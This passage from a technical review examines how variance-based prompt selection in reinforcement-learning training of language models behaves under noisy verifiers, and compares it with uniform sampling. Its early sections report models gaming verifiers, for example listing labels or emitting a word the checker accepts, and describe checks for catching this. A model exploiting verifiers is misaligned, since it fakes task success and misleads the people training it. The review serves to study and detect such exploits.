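A more serious problem arises when a response can pass the verifier without doing the task. Suppose a model can't solve a prompt but uses an exploit in a share f of its attempts. The variance of its scores is f(1 − f), which is 0.01 at f = 0.01, 0.16 at 0.2 and 0.25 at 0.5. As training reinforces the exploit and f rises toward 0.5, a method that selects for variance would choose the prompt more often. From the scores alone, the prompt looks the same as a hard one that the model is starting to solve.

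Gupta and Joshi describe several cases of models gaming verifiers. On a logic benchmark, the checker tested only whether a response labelled the examples correctly. On up to 74% of hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding the rule behind them. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, the verifier accepted any response containing a particular word, and true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. The model didn't adopt another exploit, which worked only half the time, because it gave too little advantage over honest attempts.

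Not every loophole leads to collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP's own tests, which accept some incorrect programs. A wrong program that passes does so every time, so these errors don't average out as random flips do. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five runs using the original tests (about three per task) and five using a stricter set (about 105 per task).

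The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but accuracy on other tasks was only 0.2 points lower than with the stricter tests, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of rewards that went to programs failing the stricter tests stayed flat during training, which suggests the model was repeating mistakes it already made, not learning to exploit the tests. An audit of 2,821 such programs confirmed that 47.6% were wrong.

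A variance-based selector could still choose these tasks. If five of a model's 16 programs pass the weak tests but none is correct, the measured variance is 0.21. Zhang trained on the same tasks in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether selection would have concentrated training on the leaky ones.

### Does training tolerate the noise?

Misleading variance would matter less if training worked well with imperfect scores, and several studies suggest that it often does:

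| Source | Model and task | Scoring errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | Flip every score in a group | Within 1 point of training on correct scores at up to 20% errors; 2 points lower at 30%; a substantial drop at 40% |
| Hou | OLMo-2 1B, grade-school maths | Flip individual scores | 91% and 106% of the gain kept at 10% errors; 61% and 83% at 30% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen and Llama models; maths, science and graph puzzles | Replace the reference answer with the model's most common wrong answer | Little loss in most settings at 30%; Llama, and Qwen on graph puzzles, degrade from 50%; Qwen keeps its gains on maths and science at up to 70% |
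| Gupta and Joshi, describing earlier work | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Flip all the scores for a question | Qwen reaches 72.0% at 40% errors, against 75.9% with none; Llama collapses at 30% |

In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of GRPO, training raises accuracy if the verifier accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones, and lowers it if the reverse is true. The first case holds when the verifier's two error rates, a and b, sum to less than 1. Errors then slow learning without changing the accuracy the model eventually reaches. Their experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks showed the predicted reversal. Real training runs are limited in length, however, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. The theory also doesn't explain why Llama collapsed at 30% flips, where a + b is only 0.6.

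Hou instead attributes the tolerance to GRPO's normalisation, arguing that it cancels the effect of random flips on the average reward. But flipped scores are still 0 or 1, so their standard deviation doesn't shrink in proportion to the reward gap between correct and incorrect responses. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, flipping 10% of scores at random on a prompt with p = 0.5 leaves the standard deviation at 0.5 and reduces the average advantage gap between those responses by 20%. Adam's rescaling may compensate for that reduction.

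The tolerance is also less certain than it appears in the table. Plesner and colleagues tested on 90 problems, and with 20% errors the 95% confidence interval for the change in score was −2.9 to +1.8 points. Hou's figures for 30% errors come from an earlier checkpoint and different questions than the figures for 10%. Gupta and Joshi report that in another study, independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

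None of the experiments in the table tests selection by variance under noise. Plesner and colleagues' whole-group flips leave each group's variance unchanged, so they couldn't change which groups a variance-based selector picks. Rahman and colleagues chose prompts with mixed outcomes before they corrupted the answers. Hou only masked unanimous groups, which leaves the choice of prompts unchanged.

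Selecting for high variance can raise the share of bad prompts in a batch. Suppose 10% of prompts have verifiers that pass half of all responses at random. With uniform sampling, these prompts make up 10% of the training batch. A method like LILO, which keeps the quarter of candidates with the highest variance, would keep all of them if it measured variance accurately, and they would then make up 40% of the batch. Training that tolerates 10% noisy prompts under uniform sampling may therefore not tolerate the larger share after selection.

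Selecting prompts by variance can also remove bad ones. If a reference answer is wrong and no response matches it, every response is marked wrong, so the variance is zero and the prompt is removed. The corrupted answers in Rahman and colleagues' experiment would be harder to remove, because the model often gives them. If eight of 16 responses are correct and five match the corrupted answer, the measured variance is still 0.21, but training reinforces the wrong answer.

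### Checking the selected prompts

A trainer can catch sampling errors by generating new responses to the selected prompts with the current model and ignoring the results that led to their selection. In the pool where 80% of prompts were easy, 45% of the selected prompts were easy ones with an unlucky sample. Requiring a second set of eight responses to contain two to six correct ones would reduce that share to 14%. The same test catches prompts the model has since learned to solve. It won't detect an unreliable verifier, which will keep producing mixed scores.

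That requires a second verifier, applied to the same responses. If the two verifiers make independent errors, the covariance between their scores is

(1 − a₁ − b₁)(1 − a₂ − b₂)p(1 − p),

where the subscripts refer to the two verifiers. The part of the variance due to errors disappears, so an impossible prompt has a covariance of zero on average, even if each verifier alone gives it mixed scores. A small group gives only a rough estimate, so the comparison works best with extra responses or for finding problems common to many prompts.

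The second verifier should work differently from the first, because the test will miss errors that both make. Xin compared four rule-based checkers and found that switching between any two changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Verifiers differed more in how often they agreed with human labels. On answers containing fractions, exact text matching agreed with people 72.0% of the time, and a more flexible numerical check agreed 98.7% of the time. On answers ending in a full stop, the numerical check agreed only 75.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a language-model verifier. Xin deliberately included many responses on which the checkers disagreed, so they would fail less often in normal use than these figures suggest.

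For code, Zhang's audit describes a check that takes little compute and can be run before training. The starting model writes 16 programs for each task, and the trainer counts those that pass the original tests but fail a stricter set. The ranking of tasks by this count closely matched their ranking by how much reward such programs later received (a correlation of 0.80). According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of that reward. Since the stricter tests are sometimes wrong too, someone should read a sample of the flagged programs before discarding a task.

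Simpler tests work for other sources of misleading variance. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question shows whether the model has learned the answer or only its letter, and removing the options makes a lucky guess less likely. If the reward has several parts, the trainer can rank prompts by the variance of correctness alone. Exploits can appear midway through training, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward. If the training reward rises while the trusted score stalls, the trainer should read the passing responses to the most frequently selected prompts.

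## Does selection by variance beat uniform sampling in controlled comparisons?

Checking the selected prompts can show that they are sound, but not that a model learns more from them than from prompts drawn at random. Most evidence on that question comes from papers that introduce a selection method, and these papers differ in model, data, algorithm and budget. A controlled comparison changes only the selection rule and repeats each run enough times to distinguish a real gain from chance.

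### One recipe and twelve seeds

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *DataFlex-RL*. Their training set had 15,000 prompts, split equally between maths, logic puzzles and science questions. Each GRPO run took 300 steps, with five responses per prompt. They tested the trained models on 12 benchmarks, averaging the scores within each subject and then across the three subjects. In the main experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B in 13 configurations, using the same 12 random seeds for each, so that every selection run could be compared with a uniform run with the same seed.

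Uniform sampling raised the overall score from 42.0% to 49.8%, a gain of 7.76 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, it gained 10.25 points. The table shows how three selection rules changed those results, in percentage points:

| Responses kept for the update | Qwen2.5-7B | 95% interval | Llama-3.1-8B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8 | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 | −1.09 | −2.84 to 0.65 |
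| The half of each group with the most varied scores (PODS) | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 | −0.71 | −2.18 to 0.76 |
| The half of the batch with the largest absolute advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 | −0.26 | −1.76 to 1.24 |

Every interval includes zero. On Qwen, the intervals for a rule based on reward per token and for four methods that reweight responses instead of discarding them also include zero.

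Liang and colleagues say that this doesn't establish equivalence. The success-rate filter could still raise Qwen's score by up to 0.82 points, about a tenth of the gain from GRPO itself, but a larger gain is unlikely in this setting. Adding logic and science didn't hide a gain in maths, since uniform sampling averaged 52.7% on the five maths benchmarks and the first two rules in the table both averaged 52.6%.

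They also trained four other models with three seeds each. The success-rate filter lowered the score by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the three smaller ones and raised it by 1.2 on Qwen2.5-14B. Keeping the most varied responses lowered the score on all four, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. That rule did worse than uniform sampling on all six models. If it had no effect, all six differences would have the same sign only about one time in 32, so it may do slight harm.

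### When the winner changes

Keeping the largest advantages gave the highest score on Qwen2.5-7B over the first three seeds but scored below uniform sampling over all 12. The interval for the success-rate filter implies that the difference between paired runs had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across seeds. With that much variation, a 95% interval from three seeds would extend about 2.9 points either way. Many reported gains from selection methods are smaller than that and come from three seeds or fewer.

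Averaging over 12 seeds doesn't remove differences between batches of experiments. Liang and colleagues ran two nominally identical controls, both of which drew equal shares of maths, logic and science and weighted every response equally. One averaged 49.77% and the other 49.00%. Three methods that adjust the mix of subjects during training beat the second control, which was their baseline, by 0.16 to 0.61 points, but none reached the first control's score.

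The ranking of methods also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 12 benchmarks, then on a set of five maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, and different methods came first. Other ways of averaging all 12 gave rankings that had a correlation of 0.88 with the original. The first two rankings disagreed mainly because the smaller set left out logic. One method had the highest logic score of the nine and the lowest science score. Many studies of selection test only maths, so their rankings may not hold for a model with broader uses.

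### A filter that only removes

Liang and colleagues selected responses after generating them, didn't replace the ones they discarded, and didn't rescale the loss to make up for the missing ones. Their experiment therefore doesn't test dynamic sampling or methods that skip prompts in advance.

This comparison does test whether groups with less variance are harmful enough to be worth removing. With five responses, a success rate strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 means two or three correct, so the filter discards groups with one or four correct, which do carry a signal. By the GRPO formula, the filter keeps 71% of the average update from a prompt with a true success rate of 0.5, and 43% at a rate of 0.2. It could improve training only if the discarded groups added more noise than signal. The filter reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that those groups were of limited use, though Adam's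 rescaling would also make up for some of the reduction in update size.

Keeping the most varied responses also adds noise to the update in this set-up, because the kept responses retain the advantages computed from the full group, and these no longer sum to zero. If one of five responses is correct, its advantage is 2 and the others have −0.5 each. Keeping the correct one and one incorrect one leaves a total of 1.5, so the update also reinforces whatever the two responses share. On average, this doesn't change the direction of the update.

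Liang and colleagues removed the same number of responses at random to separate the effect of choosing responses from the effect of discarding some. In three-seed runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the success-rate filter scored 53.8% and matching random removal scored 54.3%. Choosing the most varied responses scored 53.4%, compared with 50.9% for matching random removal, but the random runs had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Training for longer, until each selection run had used at least as many response tokens as the uniform run, raised the scores of these two rules but lowered that of the largest-advantage rule.

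### Filtering in longer runs

Three hundred steps may be too few for a small benefit to build up. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study which design choices matter in long runs. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths and measured its success rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same dataset. They fitted each run with the curve

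R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute used, R₀ the starting success rate and A the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Khatri and colleagues tested masking unanimous groups without replacing them. In runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours with a basic recipe, masking raised the fitted ceiling. They then combined it with other changes in a recipe called ScaleRL and removed one component at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Removing masking left the ceiling about the same. The ceilings of all the variants were within 0.02 of one another, the margin of error they had estimated from three repeated runs. The components mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling.

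The longer runs deserve more weight because a ceiling estimated from a short run relies heavily on extrapolation. With ScaleRL's fitted values, a run makes 70% of its eventual gain by 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also warns that the plateau is typically far beyond what runs with limited compute can reach. A small effect also makes sense because ScaleRL has no KL penalty, so masking changes only the size of each update.

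ScaleRL also permanently removes a prompt once the model has solved it at least 90% of the time. This too raised the ceiling in the short runs, but none of the longer runs listed leaves it out, so its value in the full recipe is less certain.

Khatri and colleagues didn't test refilling the batch, because they expected it to act like a larger batch. In their batch-size experiments, going from 768 to 2,048 raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, which is more than the margin of error, but it also raised C_mid from about 2,500 to 10,900 GPU-hours. If refilling has a similar effect, it could look wasteful in a short run but worthwhile in a long one.

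*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a later scaling study, tested masking on easy and hard problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On hard problems, masking the KL penalty and entropy bonus for unanimous groups reduced instability, but training was still unstable when the model occasionally found a correct response. The study's final recipe for hard problems drops both terms.

### Accuracy, responses and hours

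A selection method can raise final accuracy, or it can reach the same accuracy with fewer responses or in less time, and it often does one of these without the others. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a method that reuses prompts whose outcomes were mixed and generates new responses to them. The method left far fewer groups of responses with identical outcomes and reached high accuracy sooner than the baseline, but its accuracy then levelled off and the baseline caught up. Stopping the comparison early would have made the method look more accurate than the baseline, when it was only faster.

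Methods trained for the same number of steps can also differ in how many responses they generate. *ReNCE* (2026), which trains by contrasting correct and incorrect responses, did better using only prompts with a success rate of at most 0.5 than using all mixed prompts. It refills the batch, so this is closer to a test of dynamic sampling than Liang and colleagues' experiment is. But a stricter limit also rejects more groups that the model has already generated, so a gain measured at the same number of steps may disappear when the methods are compared at the same number of generated responses.

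Methods that generate the same number of responses can still take different amounts of time. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Qu and colleagues measured 40 hours for uniform sampling, 77 for dynamic sampling and 49 for GPS, which chose prompts that led to longer responses. Selecting the prompts may also take time. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, compare what different methods need to estimate a prompt's value. Some reuse scores from training with almost no overhead, while one trains a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model alongside the policy, which adds 14% to the running time.

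Favourable results from agent training also need to be judged against the compute used. RAGEN-2, by Wang and colleagues, reports gains from filtering by reward variance with four algorithms and several models. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, filtered runs with at least four attempts per prompt matched or beat a run with one attempt at each of 128 prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains need no additional compute. Noise from the environment may partly explain why their results differ from those of Liang and colleagues.

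*SCALECUA* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, gives more attempts to tasks near the limit of the agent's ability. It reports higher reward throughout training than uniform sampling, DAPO or a curriculum. However, training reward is a poor basis for comparison when methods train on different tasks, because choosing easier tasks also raises it, so a fair comparison needs a common test set.

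### Choosing prompts by their influence

Selection might do better with a signal that outcome variance leaves out: how much training on one prompt improves results on others. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, estimate this directly. Their method, CROPI, works as follows:

1. Before training, the starting model generates several responses to every training prompt and to a small set of validation prompts.
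2. At the start of each phase, usually 200 steps long, the trainer uses those stored responses to estimate the current model's gradient on each prompt.
3. It compresses the gradients and ranks the training prompts by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the average validation gradient.
4. GRPO trains on the top tenth of the prompts until the next phase.

CROPI uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on the length of a gradient. For an exact gradient, outcome variance affects only the length, so it does not affect CROPI's selection, except that CROPI leaves out prompts on which the starting model's responses were all correct or all wrong.

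Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 47,000 maths problems. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, which was 64.2% before training:

| Training prompts | When chosen | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | n/a | 68.0% | 69.4% |
| Random tenth | Every phase | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Tenth with highest p(1 − p) | Once | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| Tenth with mixed outcomes | Once | 68.4% | 69.3% |
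| Tenth with highest influence | Once | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| Tenth with highest influence (CROPI) | Every phase | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The random tenth is a control that shows CROPI's gain didn't come just from training on fewer prompts. It also shows that ranking by p(1 − p) helped, since ranking scored 1.0 point higher than the random tenth after 1,000 steps. That made up for most of the loss from using fewer prompts, but training on all the prompts, which is ordinary uniform sampling, still did slightly better. Ranking by p(1 − p) also had no advantage over choosing prompts with mixed outcomes.

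When Zhu and colleagues selected data only once, influence wasn't clearly a better signal than variance. It scored 0.3 points higher after 500 steps and 0.4 lower after 1,000. CROPI's advantage appeared when they updated the selection every phase, but they didn't try updating the p(1 − p) ranking as often, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from influence and how much from keeping the selection current. *IRDS* (2026), a study of another selection method, treats its main baselines more equally. Each one, including random choice, selects 20% of the same set of prompts and trains with the same GRPO recipe.

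CROPI also used information that the other rules lacked, because its validation prompts came from the test benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues excluded those prompts from the reported scores, but CROPI could still favour training problems that resembled the test. On four benchmarks it hadn't used for selection, it averaged 29.6% after 1,000 steps, compared with 27.1% for uniform sampling, though it was 0.6 points behind after 500 steps. The paper reports one figure per method, so variation between seeds could account for differences of this size.

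The prompts that CROPI favoured were easier than those a variance-based rule would choose. On the 100 prompts it ranked highest for MATH, the current model's average success rate rose from 0.75 to 0.87 over training. Their average outcome variance was therefore at most 0.19 at the start and 0.11 at the end.

CROPI reached uniform sampling's accuracy in 2.66 times fewer steps. Selection added 1.2 hours to each phase's 5.2 hours of training, which reduced the speed-up to about 2.2 times. These figures don't include the time spent generating the initial responses. When both methods ran for the same time, CROPI's accuracy was 0.9 points higher after 12 and 18 hours and 0.6 points higher after 24. Such a small lead is consistent with the speed-up because accuracy rises so slowly late in training that uniform sampling can take many hours to gain less than a point.
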